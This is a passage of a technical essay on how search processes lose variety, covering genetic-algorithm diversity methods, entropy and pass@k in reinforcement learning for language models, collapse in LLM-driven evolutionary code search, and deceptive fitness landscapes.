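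The researchers then removed the bonuses for quarters and halves. They expected the search to slow down without these stepping stones, but it took only 427 generations. The bonuses had slowed the search because they gave the first string with a completed quarter a score of 32, while a string with one block scored 8. Descendants of the fitter string filled nearly the whole population within a few generations, carrying any zeros it had elsewhere. Blocks that other strings had already completed became rare or vanished, and the search had to find them again. The zeros had spread only because they shared a string with a completed quarter, which is called hitchhiking. Without the bonus, the same string scored 16, so its spread did less damage.

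The gap of 163 generations is more than twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that intermediate rewards might help with longer strings or different bonuses. In a follow-up, they rewarded only the eight blocks, and a single climber that accepted equally fit changes needed about a tenth as many evaluations as the population. They attributed this partly to hitchhiking.

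### Four ways to protect variety

Designers can slow a takeover in several ways, and these work well when lost variety is the only problem. They stop helping when nearly every slope leads away from the best candidate, as in a small trap landscape of 20-bit strings. Each string scores one point per zero, except the string of 20 ones, which scores 25. Steepest climbing reaches the string of 20 ones only from that string and its 20 neighbours, which make up 21 of the 1,048,576 possible starts. From every other start, it reaches the string of 20 zeros.

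Fitness sharing, which Goldberg and Jon Richardson introduced in 1987, makes similar candidates divide their fitness. Candidate i has the shared fitness

f′(i) = f(i) / Σⱼ sh(dᵢⱼ), where sh(d) = 1 − (d/σ)^α if d < σ, and 0 otherwise.

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between candidates i and j, such as the number of differing bits, and σ is the distance beyond which they no longer share fitness. The exponent α, usually 1, sets how fast sharing weakens with distance. The sum includes the candidate itself, so ten identical copies with no other neighbours each get a tenth of their fitness. Suppose 90 candidates occupy two distant peaks with heights 20 and 25. If selection copies candidates in proportion to shared fitness, the population settles at 40 on the lower peak and 50 on the higher, because shared fitness is then equal on both peaks (20/40 = 25/50).

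Sharing would thus keep both peaks of the trap once the search had found them, but it does little to help find the better one. As the string of 20 zeros becomes crowded, sharing favours candidates elsewhere. But a lone string with 19 ones scores only 1, while any of the 184,756 strings with 10 ones scores 10 when alone, so most of the population spreads out far from the better peak. The designer also has to choose σ without knowing how far apart the peaks are.

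Crowding limits which candidates can replace each other. De Jong's original version made each new candidate replace the most similar of a few randomly chosen members. In a later version by Samir Mahfoud, a child competes only with the parent it resembles more. On the ten-position landscape, the search discarded position 6, its only candidate in the higher peak's basin. Crowding would have kept a candidate in that basin, because a child at position 7 competes only with its parent at 6, and a grandchild can then reach the global peak at 8. On the trap, however, each line of descent behaves like a separate climber, and almost every one gains zeros until it reaches the same local peak.

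An island model splits the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange candidates. Suppose five islands of 50 candidates form a one-way ring, and every 20 generations each island sends a copy of its best candidate to the next. With tournaments of two, a new best candidate takes over its own island in about 8 generations and all five in roughly 70 to 90, compared with about 10 in a single population of 250. The delay gives other islands time to improve their own solutions, much as Wright imagined for local populations. But all five islands use the same fitness function. In the trap, they climb separately to the same string of 20 zeros, and there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the 250 random starts is one of the 21 favourable strings.

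Age layers protect new candidates from old ones. In the method that Gregory Hornby introduced in 2006, a candidate's age is the number of generations since its oldest ancestor was created at random. Candidates compete only with others in their age range, and the youngest layer regularly receives new random candidates. A new line of descent therefore has time to improve before it competes with lines that have been improving for hundreds of generations. A candidate that becomes too old for its layer moves to the next one only if it is fit enough. On the trap, with 50 new strings at a time, only about one batch in 1,000 would contain a favourable start.

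All four methods change which candidates compete, but they still pick the winners by the same fitness measure. Low-scoring stepping stones need some other protection, such as archives that sort candidates by behaviour.

### The same arithmetic in a learner

Some searches store probabilities instead of candidates, as the compact genetic algorithm does, and they can lose variety in the same way. Suppose a learner uses approach i to a problem with probability pᵢ and earns reward rᵢ. A common update is

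p′ᵢ ∝ pᵢ · exp(ηrᵢ),

where η sets the size of each step and the new probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. This is the same as selection that copies candidates in proportion to a fitness of exp(ηr). Each update multiplies the ratio between two approaches by exp(η × the difference in their rewards).

Suppose an approach has a 10% share and its reward is 0.5 below that of its only rival. At η = 1, ten updates multiply its odds by e⁻⁵, and its share falls to about 0.07%. In theory the share never reaches zero, but a learner that tries eight approaches per update will now use this one in only about one update out of 170. If further improvement would have made it the better approach, the learner has almost no chance of finding out.

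Variety can also rise for a while. If the approach with the 10% share had the higher reward, its share would reach half between the fourth and fifth updates, and variety would be greatest at that point. Further updates would remove the other approach.

With this rule, equally rewarded approaches keep their relative shares, apart from sampling luck. The basic policy-gradient method, a standard way to train neural networks on rewards, does not preserve these shares. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the update for a simplified model in which each action has its own adjustable score. The update multiplies each action's probability p by exp(η·p·A) and then rescales, where η is the step size and the advantage A is the action's reward minus the average reward. Because p appears in the exponent, a common action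 gains more than a rare one with the same above-average reward.

Suppose two approaches always give the right answer, one with a 60% share and the other with 10%. A third, with 30%, is always wrong. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.7, so both correct approaches have an advantage of 0.3. At η = 1, one update multiplies their probabilities by e^0.18 and e^0.03. The ratio between them grows from 6 to about 7, although they are equally good.

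### Entropy and reward in language models

Developers train language models in this way on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For each problem, the model writes several answers, often eight, and the program marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. In a popular version called GRPO, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem gives no training signal.

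Researchers often measure the remaining variety with entropy, the average uncertainty in the model's next token (a word or part of a word). Entropy is 0 if one token always has probability 1, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if there are always two equally likely tokens.

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on mathematics or coding. In runs of 2,400 steps, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the improvement came in the first 200 steps. Accuracy R on test problems closely followed a curve with two fitted constants, a and b, and entropy H:

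R = −a·exp(H) + b.

According to this curve, accuracy reaches its maximum, b − a, when entropy falls to zero. Each further drop in entropy also adds less accuracy than the last, so a fall from 0.5 to 0 adds about 60% as much as a fall from 1 to 0.5. For one family of models, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 36 steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

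Their explanation matches the learner above. For a closely related update that multiplies probabilities by exp(ηA), they give the change in entropy as approximately

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log p, A).

Cov is the covariance. It is positive when likely actions tend to have above-average rewards, and entropy then falls. A rare action with a high reward pushes entropy up. During basic policy-gradient training of a model with 7 billion parameters, measurements of the corresponding quantity stayed positive throughout, and entropy kept falling.

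A close fit does not prove that low entropy stops progress, since both quantities change during training. Cui and colleagues tested this by restricting updates to the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. KL-Cov penalises large changes to those tokens, while Clip-Cov leaves some of them out of the update. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to the training code, reports that KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than the level at which ordinary GRPO's entropy plateaued. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.8% to 52.2% for the 32-billion-parameter model, but only from 38.6% to 40.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

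Later results make entropy look less reliable as a guide. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One of them, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early on and still scored 61.0% and 71.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Methods that kept more entropy did not consistently score higher. With Clip-Cov, the larger model's score even fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, as its answers grew until they hit the length limit. Cui and colleagues note that other researchers had seen different entropy patterns and that their own law may not be universal.

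Entropy is a poor measure of useful variety because it counts all uncertainty alike. It can be high when a model varies the wording of a step but always uses the same method, and random errors raise it too. But very low entropy may come with problems that accuracy doesn't measure. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links more severe entropy loss to worse calibration, meaning a poorer match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

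### One attempt or many

A more direct test of variety is to let a model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Pass@1 can therefore rise while pass@256 falls. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 30% to 80% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.05%. The average success rate for a single attempt goes up from 16% to 40%. But with 256 attempts, the chance of solving the harder problem drops from 99% to 12%.

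Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, coding and problems with images. They compared trained models with the base models that training started from, taking up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

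The researchers also tracked one model with 7 billion parameters during training, using 821 mathematics problems that they had kept out of it.

| Training steps | 0 | 150 | 300 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in one attempt, on average | 10.2% | 25.1% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| Solved at least once in 256 attempts | 69.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain with one attempt came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss with 256 attempts came later. Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model could solve. Of 30 problems from a 2024 competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, and a trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the base model solved all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved.

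Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score in mathematics, because the grader checks only the final answer. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest competition problems. The base model had produced at least one sound derivation for five of the six problems they could judge. Coding results are harder to explain by luck, because a program has to pass a series of tests.

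Lost entropy explains only part of the decline. Yue and colleagues made the trained model's output more random until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model improved slightly but still did worse than the base model when both were given many attempts. This makes sense if training has nearly removed some methods, because adding randomness to each word rarely restores a whole line of reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, did raise the entire pass@k curve above the base model's.

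### Whether training can extend what a model solves

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training methods then in use did not produce new reasoning abilities. A group at Nvidia reported the opposite in 2025 with a method called ProRL. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy of itself, and from time to time they replaced that copy with a more recent version. The trained model solved some problems that the base model never solved in any attempt, and it improved most where the base model had been weak.

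The penalty alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Yue and colleagues had tried a small penalty of this kind without replacing the reference copy, and pass@128 was well below that of training with no penalty. The choice of problems may matter more. In controlled experiments reported in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only when the model's earlier training had not covered the task heavily and the practice problems were near the edge of what the model could do. Standard mathematics benchmarks do not meet the first condition, which could account for much of the disagreement. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes that success depends heavily on how close the base model already is to solving the task.

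Problems that are too hard give ordinary training nothing to copy. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model would need to learn from these very problems to go beyond its present abilities. To address this, it proposes a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems.

Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), the broadest comparison from that year, found that training did little to extend the range of problems that models could solve. It compared 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models from which their training had started, all of which already wrote out long reasoning. Yang divided each gain in pass@1 into gains from finishing an answer before the token limit, from being right more often once finished, and from solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The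 last of these, after subtracting the reverse case in which only the starting model succeeded, was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in accuracy after training came from finishing more or fewer answers within the limit. Giving the starting models more tokens often made up for their lack of training. On problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the starting models' accuracy rose from 44% to 80% when they had 64,000 tokens, while the trained models scored 68% with 4,000. When the limit was high enough from the start, most of the gain came from being right more often.

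Eight attempts are too few to show that a problem is beyond a model. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing all eight. Yang therefore took more samples or read the answers for 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and confirmed only 3.5% of them. The 20 models included ProRL v2, a later version of Nvidia's model, whose whole gain on physics at its training limit came from finishing in time. That result doesn't cover the logic puzzles in ProRL's training, so it leaves part of Nvidia's claim untested.

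Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, give evidence that a falling pass@k can hide real gains. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs. Between the 5th and 20th epochs, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During the same training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more became unsolvable. Some of these changes must be luck, because a problem with a 0.1% success rate has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

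They traced the losses to training on problems that the model could already solve. If one answer in eight is right, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, and at least one success in 256 attempts is practically certain. Further updates on that problem can't raise pass@256, but they still concentrate probability on the most common solutions. By the end of training, the model got at least seven of eight answers right on 64.3% of the problems, up from 16.0%.

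Chen and colleagues then updated the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong. GRPO provides no learning signal on these problems, so they used a rule that makes each wrong answer less likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on two hard benchmarks. This training could preserve variety because, according to the covariance formula, moving probability away from wrong answers raises entropy when those answers are the common ones.

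A less strict version, which gives most weight to problems with few successes, scored 75.6% on MATH500 with one attempt and 96.6% with 256. GRPO scored 77.5% and 93.0%, and the base model 64.5% and 96.2%. On a harder set of 30 competition problems, the new method solved 19 within 256 attempts, GRPO 14 and the base model 16. The experiments used one training set and models of about one size. A simpler change, stopping another training method after 5 passes instead of 20, gave part of the benefit. On one hard benchmark, it raised the score with 256 attempts from 77.9% to 79.4% but lowered the score with one attempt by about three points.

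## When a language model proposes the candidates

Random mutation does not favour particular solutions. If every bit of a string is equally likely to flip, a population loses variety only through selection or drift. A language model that writes the new candidates favours some changes over others because of its training data, and it may propose the same few kinds repeatedly. Variety can then disappear before selection has compared any candidates. This can happen even if the model's weights never change, so it is separate from the entropy loss that comes with training on rewards.

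### A model that writes and a program that scores

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a system that pairs a language model with an automatic evaluator. One of its problems was to find large cap sets. A cap set is a set of points on a grid, with three possible values for each coordinate, in which no three points lie on a line. FunSearch evolves a short function that gives each point a priority, rather than searching for the points directly. A fixed program then adds points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. The function's score is the size of the finished set.

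Each round has four steps:

1. FunSearch picks one of its islands and draws two functions from it, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It puts both in a prompt, the worse one first, followed by the opening line of a third version.
3. The language model writes the third version.
4. The evaluator runs the new function and stores it with its score, or discards it if it fails.

FunSearch also periodically empties the worse half of its islands and restarts each from a top function on a surviving island. With about a million samples from the model, it found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before.

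Google DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, rewrites whole files containing hundreds of lines of code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that it needs thousands of samples, while FunSearch used millions. They tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method.

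AlphaEvolve has since proved useful beyond mathematics. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that it cut a DNA-sequencing tool's errors by 30% and improved a logistics company's routing efficiency by 10.4%. In theoretical computer science, according to Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, it found graphs with certain extreme properties on up to 163 nodes, while earlier computer-assisted work had reached 10. Open-source systems such as OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve use the same approach, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. All these systems need a score that a computer can calculate, so they can't handle tasks that depend on experiments done by hand.

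### Mutation without selection

In a full search, it is hard to tell whether variety disappears because of the model's proposals or because of selection. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, therefore removed selection. They gave a model a short program for steering an agent around a grid, asked for a mutated version, accepted any valid program it returned, and repeated this 300 times to form a chain. At each step the prompt contained the current program, the allowed commands and an instruction. They ran 150 chains on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. For comparison, they ran 150 chains of classical mutation, which replaces a random part of the program with a randomly generated one.

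A program's structure is what remains after a placeholder replaces each action, direction and test, so "if there is a wall ahead, turn left" and "if there is a hazard on the right, move forward" have the same structure. Classical chains visited an average of about 270 distinct programs and 143 distinct structures. The median language-model chain visited about 10 structures, and 87% of language-model chains visited fewer than 20. In each of the chains that visited fewer than 20, more than 93% of the 300 mutations led back to a structure that the chain had already visited.

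Many chains ended up alternating between two programs. Suppose a model turns program A into program B 98% of the time, and B back into A equally often. A chain that reaches either one will alternate for about 50 steps on average before it leaves. Random mutation rarely reverses its last change exactly.

The prompt's wording strongly affected the results. Gurkan and colleagues repeated four of the prompts 30 times each. "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to 269 programs and 140 structures on average, about as many as classical mutation. "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to 52 programs but only 1.7 structures. A model that swaps left for right has arguably followed that second instruction, so part of the gap between the model and the classical operator reflects what the researchers requested. But the request doesn't explain everything, because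 prompts with similar meanings gave very different results.

The results also depended on the model. Across four prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 kept to a single structure almost from the start, with as few as 6 programs in a chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225 structures. Gurkan and colleagues ran only one chain for each pair of model and prompt, so the ranking of models is uncertain. They also used a tiny programming language and did not check whether programs with the same structure behaved differently.

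Real systems put earlier programs and their scores in the prompt, and selection may push the model towards new ones, but repetition still occurs. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs of four systems, each with 100 rounds of search. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the run. The most common edits adjusted numerical constants, although changes to a program's overall design were more likely to raise its score. The best program at the end was typically only four to six edits away from the starting program, so most rounds went into branches that did not lead to it. Repeated lines are not a reliable measure of repeated ideas, because a deleted line can return as part of a different idea and an old idea can be written in new code. Finding out whether a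 search has run out of ideas therefore requires some way of counting the ideas themselves.

### Many candidates, few principles

*An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (Ran, Jia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a candidate from a principle, the design idea that a family of candidates shares. One of the paper's tasks is to write fast GPU kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a graphics chip. A kernel might pad its input and process it in one large matrix multiplication, or split the input into blocks, process them in parallel and merge the results. These are two principles, and each allows dozens of kernels with different block sizes and other details.

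If P(p) is the probability that the search uses principle p, the chance that it next proposes candidate x is

P(x) = Σₚ P(p) · P(x | p).

A search has collapsed onto a few principles if P(p) has concentrated on them and stopped changing. It can still produce new candidates, because P(x | p) may remain broad.

Nobody can observe P(p) directly, so Ran and colleagues label the best candidates found so far and calculate an effective count. If πₚ is the share of candidates with label p,

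N_eff = exp(−Σₚ πₚ ln πₚ).

The effective count is the exponential of the entropy. Two labels with 25 candidates each give an effective count of 2. If one label has 49 candidates and the other has 1, the count is only 1.10, because the second label hardly contributes.

A low count isn't necessarily bad, since a good search should narrow as it approaches the best answer. Ran and colleagues therefore look for three conditions: a large gap to a known better solution, narrowing to a few principles, and a long plateau, meaning one that begins with at least 30% of the budget unspent. All three together give strong support for harmful collapse. A large gap with only one of the other two usually gives limited support, and without a large gap, collapse is not established.

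| | Molecules | Network | GPU kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Design a drug-like molecule, scored from 0 to 5 on five properties | Choose 5 of 217 nodes whose average tracks the whole network | Make one of four operations run fast |
| Large gap | Score below 4.3, when the best known is 4.699 | Error at least twice that of a published solution | At least twice as slow as an expert's kernel |
| Narrowing | At most 3 effective scaffolds (core structures) in the top 50 | At most 31.9 effective nodes in the top 50 sets | At most 2 effective routes in the top 10 |
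| Gain still allowed on a plateau | 0.01 points | 1% of the error | 10% of the remaining gap |

They tested several optimizers built on language models, mostly one called ExLLM, with models that included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Of the 161 runs they could assess, 126 (78.3%) showed some evidence of collapse. The evidence was strong in 89 runs (55.3%) and limited in 37. The safer estimate is 55.3%, because some runs with limited evidence reached their plateau late or never clearly narrowed.

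In the molecule task, ExLLM's 50 best candidates had about 40 effective scaffolds after the first generation and between 1.2 and 2.6 at the end, depending on the model. Variety among candidates can be misleading. About 83% of the molecules the older GPT-4o proposed were new, compared with 12% to 34% for the four newer models, but its 50 best had an effective count of 1.06 because nearly all were variations on one scaffold.

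### When narrowing does no harm

Ran and colleagues included two control tasks to check that their test doesn't count every search that narrows as collapsed. In one, the optimizer had to choose four dolphins from a social network of 62. There are only 557,845 possible choices, so a computer can find the best by checking them all. Most of the 25 runs narrowed sharply, but the average result for every combination of optimizer and model was within about 5% of the optimum. The other control was a simple GPU operation called RMSNorm. All 25 runs produced kernels that took less than half as long as the expert's, and 24 of them ended with at most two effective routes. None of these 50 runs counted as collapsed, and none is among the 161.

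Narrowing is harmless when a run settles on a good principle, which helps explain how such systems can set records while so many individual runs stall. One such run is enough for a record, whereas the 78.3% figure counts every run. Romera-Paredes and colleagues repeated FunSearch on some problems and reported the best result. The collapse study also did not test AlphaEvolve. *AgentDiscover* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve's archive combines islands with MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best candidate of each kind.

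### Adding variety or a better idea

The usual response to a plateau is to make the proposals more varied. Ran and colleagues tried five ways of doing this on the molecule task.

| Change to the search | Runs | Strong support | Limited support | Not established | Mean best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ExLLM with four models) | 20 | 16 | 3 | 1 | 4.03 |
| One proposal in ten ignores existing molecules | 20 | 14 | 3 | 3 | 4.05 |
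| More random sampling (three models) | 15 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 4.09 |
| Search of literature and databases | 20 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 4.11 |
| Two language models propose together | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4.17 |
| Several models, one of them trained during the search | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4.29 |

Across the 65 modified runs, 73.8% still gave some support for collapse. Ran and colleagues call the benefits limited and inconsistent, which fits the scores well, since only four of the 65 runs exceeded 4.6. More encouragingly, searching the literature cut the strong cases of collapse from 16 to 9 out of 20, although the average score rose by only 0.08, about an eighth of the distance to the best known molecule. All the changes applied from the first round, so the experiment tests whether variety prevents collapse, not whether it can rescue a search that is already stuck.

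The researchers also gave the models a hint, a better principle taken from the reference solution, without revealing the solution. On molecules, a hint given after 40% of the budget raised DeepSeek's average from 4.00 to 4.70, the best known score, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 3.98 to 4.49. GPT-5.4 and Qwen did not improve. When the hint came at the start, GPT-5.4 reached 4.26, but Qwen did slightly worse than with no hint. But on the 217-node network, Qwen benefited most, with 53% less error on average, and Claude Sonnet 5 did not benefit.

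For kernels, more detailed advice wasn't reliably better. A general warning from the start to try a fundamentally different approach made the final kernels 1.17 times as fast on average. Naming the expert's strategy reduced them to 0.83 times the original speed, and adding an outline of how to implement it raised that to 1.07. Results varied widely, and even the general warning made 12 of 48 runs worse. A model that is told the right strategy can adopt it and still be unable to write a fast kernel for it.

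### Good ideas with weak first versions

A new principle is usually rough at first, while the old one it is compared with has already been refined by the search. Ran and colleagues followed 186 routes that appeared after the first route in kernel runs, and compared each route's first kernel with the run's best kernel at that point.

| First kernel on the new route | Routes | Median number of later kernels on that route | Share of routes never tried again |
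|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than the best so far | 73 | 59 | 3% |
| Up to twice as slow | 69 | 5 | 23% |
| More than twice as slow | 44 | 1 | 36% |

The pattern was the same for routes that appeared with at least 50 of the 200 attempts left, so a shortage of attempts doesn't explain it. A route's first score is a poor guide to what it can become. The expert's route appeared 18 times, and in 16 of those cases its first kernel was slower than the best so far, yet in 11 of the 18 the route later produced the run's fastest kernel. One run with Claude Sonnet 5 began the expert's route with a kernel almost four times slower than its best. After 63 more kernels, it ended with one that took two thirds of the expert's time. Dropping the other routes may still have been sensible, because the data are observational and nobody forced a search to persist with routes it would have dropped.

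This neglect resembles the way a population loses low-scoring stepping stones, but a model's prompt can make it worse. If the prompt shows mainly high-scoring programs, the model is unlikely to return to a route that scored badly once. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes a design that might help, in which a persistent agent runs experiments and improves a candidate before its formal evaluation. The candidate is then more developed when it is evaluated than one produced by a single request to a model.

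### Ways out of a plateau

In *PACEvolve*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) blame much of the stagnation on the history in the prompt. Most attempts fail, so the history fills with failures, and the model keeps proposing variations on them. PACEvolve stores general ideas separately from the experiments that test them, and a language model checks whether each new idea differs from the stored ones. When its lists are full, the system summarises old experiments and drops the least promising ideas. It also keeps a permanent record of failures so that it doesn't repeat them.

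PACEvolve also measures whether the search is still making progress. If sₜ is the lowest error found by round t, and r is the target, the relative progress in that round is

Rₜ = (sₜ₋₁ − sₜ) / (sₜ₋₁ − r).

With a target of zero, a drop from 10 to 8 counts the same as a drop from 0.1 to 0.08, because each closes 20% of the gap. The system then keeps a running average,

mₜ = β·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·Rₜ,

where β sets how slowly the average forgets. At β = 0.9, twenty rounds without improvement reduce it to 12% of its earlier value. When the average falls below a threshold, the search returns to an earlier state, more often one from near the beginning, and removes everything since then from the prompt. If several islands are running, it may instead combine its work with that of another island, preferably one that has made more progress.

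Yan and colleagues tested this on recovering the equation of an oscillator from data, with ten runs of 1,000 rounds for each system. PACEvolve's typical error was about a fifth of that of OpenEvolve, the next best on average, and its worst run was also better than OpenEvolve's worst. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on 14 of 16 GPU kernels. When the researchers added its parts one at a time, backtracking eliminated the worst runs but made the best ones slightly worse, since it uses rounds that could have gone to refining a good solution. Exchange between islands then improved the average. Ten runs are few when results vary this much, but one would expect backtracking to have this drawback, because a search that gives up its position whenever progress slows will sometimes abandon a route that was about to lead to a better solution.

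Other systems from 2026 also act on ideas instead of individual programs, or wait for signs of stagnation before they intervene:

- Li and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs*, search for useful ways to combine the columns of a data table. Each of five families of formulas has its own island, so a family that succeeds early can't take over. When an island stops improving, a language model combines one of its formulas with one from another family.
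- Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExpEvolve*, extract general ideas from past attempts and use them to guide the search when it reaches a plateau. On 11 mathematical tasks, the system needed up to five times fewer samples.
- *MLEvolve* (2026) starts a new branch when the whole search stagnates, building it from the best attempts on several existing branches.

Separate islands protect only the families that a designer thought to separate. The other two methods can combine ideas the search has already found, but this may not help if those ideas all share the same flaw.

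A stagnation trigger can also miss the problem. PiEvo, one of the optimizers that Ran and colleagues tested, keeps a list of principles and revises it when results differ from its predictions. If a principle performs as badly as predicted, PiEvo may never replace it. In one molecule run, 90% of the last 1,000 proposals used a single strategy based on large rings, and the best score stalled at 3.90.

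### How far the diagnosis depends on its yardsticks

Ran and colleagues varied their thresholds on 82 kernel runs, of which 49 met all three conditions at the standard settings. The definition of narrowing hardly mattered, since a limit of 1.5 effective routes gave 47 cases and a limit of 3 gave 50. The definition of a long plateau mattered more. Requiring 20% of the budget to remain gave 55 cases, while requiring 50% gave 36. The share of collapsed runs ranges from 44% to 67%, depending on how early a search must stall to count.

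The labels can mislead as well. PiEvo's best molecules had about 31 effective scaffolds on average, which suggests diversity, but in the run with the large rings many scaffolds followed the same strategy. On the 217-node network, Qwen's runs used about 99 effective nodes, far above the limit for narrowing. Yet ExLLM's saved search notes include a rule to choose evenly spaced node numbers, which has no obvious connection with the network. Counting different principles requires first defining what makes them different, and each new task needs its own definition.

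A run can also fall short of the reference solution for reasons other than narrowing. The best known molecule came from 100 runs of ExLLM, so a single run would usually fall short of it even if nothing had gone wrong. The 4.3 threshold partly allows for this. For kernels, the gap may partly reflect how well a model writes GPU code. On one operation, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 both ended with about one effective route, but Sonnet's kernels took 24% less time than the expert's, while GPT-5.4's took 28 times as long. Narrowing alone can't explain that difference. GPT-5.4 may have settled on a worse route or implemented a reasonable one badly, and the three-part test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

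A better reference can also change how a finished search is classified. The RMSNorm runs count as harmless because they beat the expert. If someone wrote a kernel five times as fast as the expert's, the kernels from all 25 runs would take more than twice as long as the new reference, and most of the runs would probably count as collapsed. When no better solution is known, the test can show that a search has narrowed and stalled, but not whether anything better was left to find.

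## How a reward can point away from the goal

A search can stall even with plenty of variety left if its score leads it away from its goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end and tightens when the fingers pull apart. If progress is measured by how far apart the fingers are, trying to make progress tightens the tube, whereas getting free requires first pushing the fingers together. The goal of freeing the fingers is correct, but the measure of progress is deceptive.

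### Patterns that mislead

David Goldberg defined deception in 1987 for evolutionary algorithms that recombine strings of bits. His definition uses schemata, patterns that fix some bits and leave the rest open. The schema 1xx0, where x can be 0 or 1, covers the strings 1000, 1010, 1100 and 1110, and its fitness is the average of their fitnesses. A random population of 160 strings contains about 80 that start with 1 but only about ten that start with 1111, so a search gets reliable averages first for schemata that fix fewer bits.

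*What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* (Forrest and Mitchell, 1993) explains the building-blocks hypothesis, according to which an evolutionary algorithm finds fit patterns with few fixed bits and recombines them into longer ones. A problem is deceptive in Goldberg's sense if combining the fittest short patterns does not lead to the global peak. Darrell Whitley later distinguished problems that contain deception from those that are fully deceptive. A problem contains deception if the fittest pattern in some set of short patterns differs on the shared bits from the fittest of the longer patterns that fix those bits and others. It is fully deceptive if the fittest pattern in every shorter set leads towards the same wrong string.

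A trap function on four bits is fully deceptive. Strings with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 ones score 3, 2, 1, 0 and 4. The best string is 1111, but any other string that contains a one gains a point by losing it. The eight strings that start with 0 average 1.5, and the eight that start with 1 average 1.125, so a search that compares these averages will prefer the wrong first bit. Longer patterns mislead it too, until all four bits are fixed. (Patterns that mix zeros and ones never have the highest average.)

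| Number of fixed bits | Average if they are all 0 | Average if they are all 1 | Average if they are all 1 and 1111 scores 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 3.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 5.25 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 20 |

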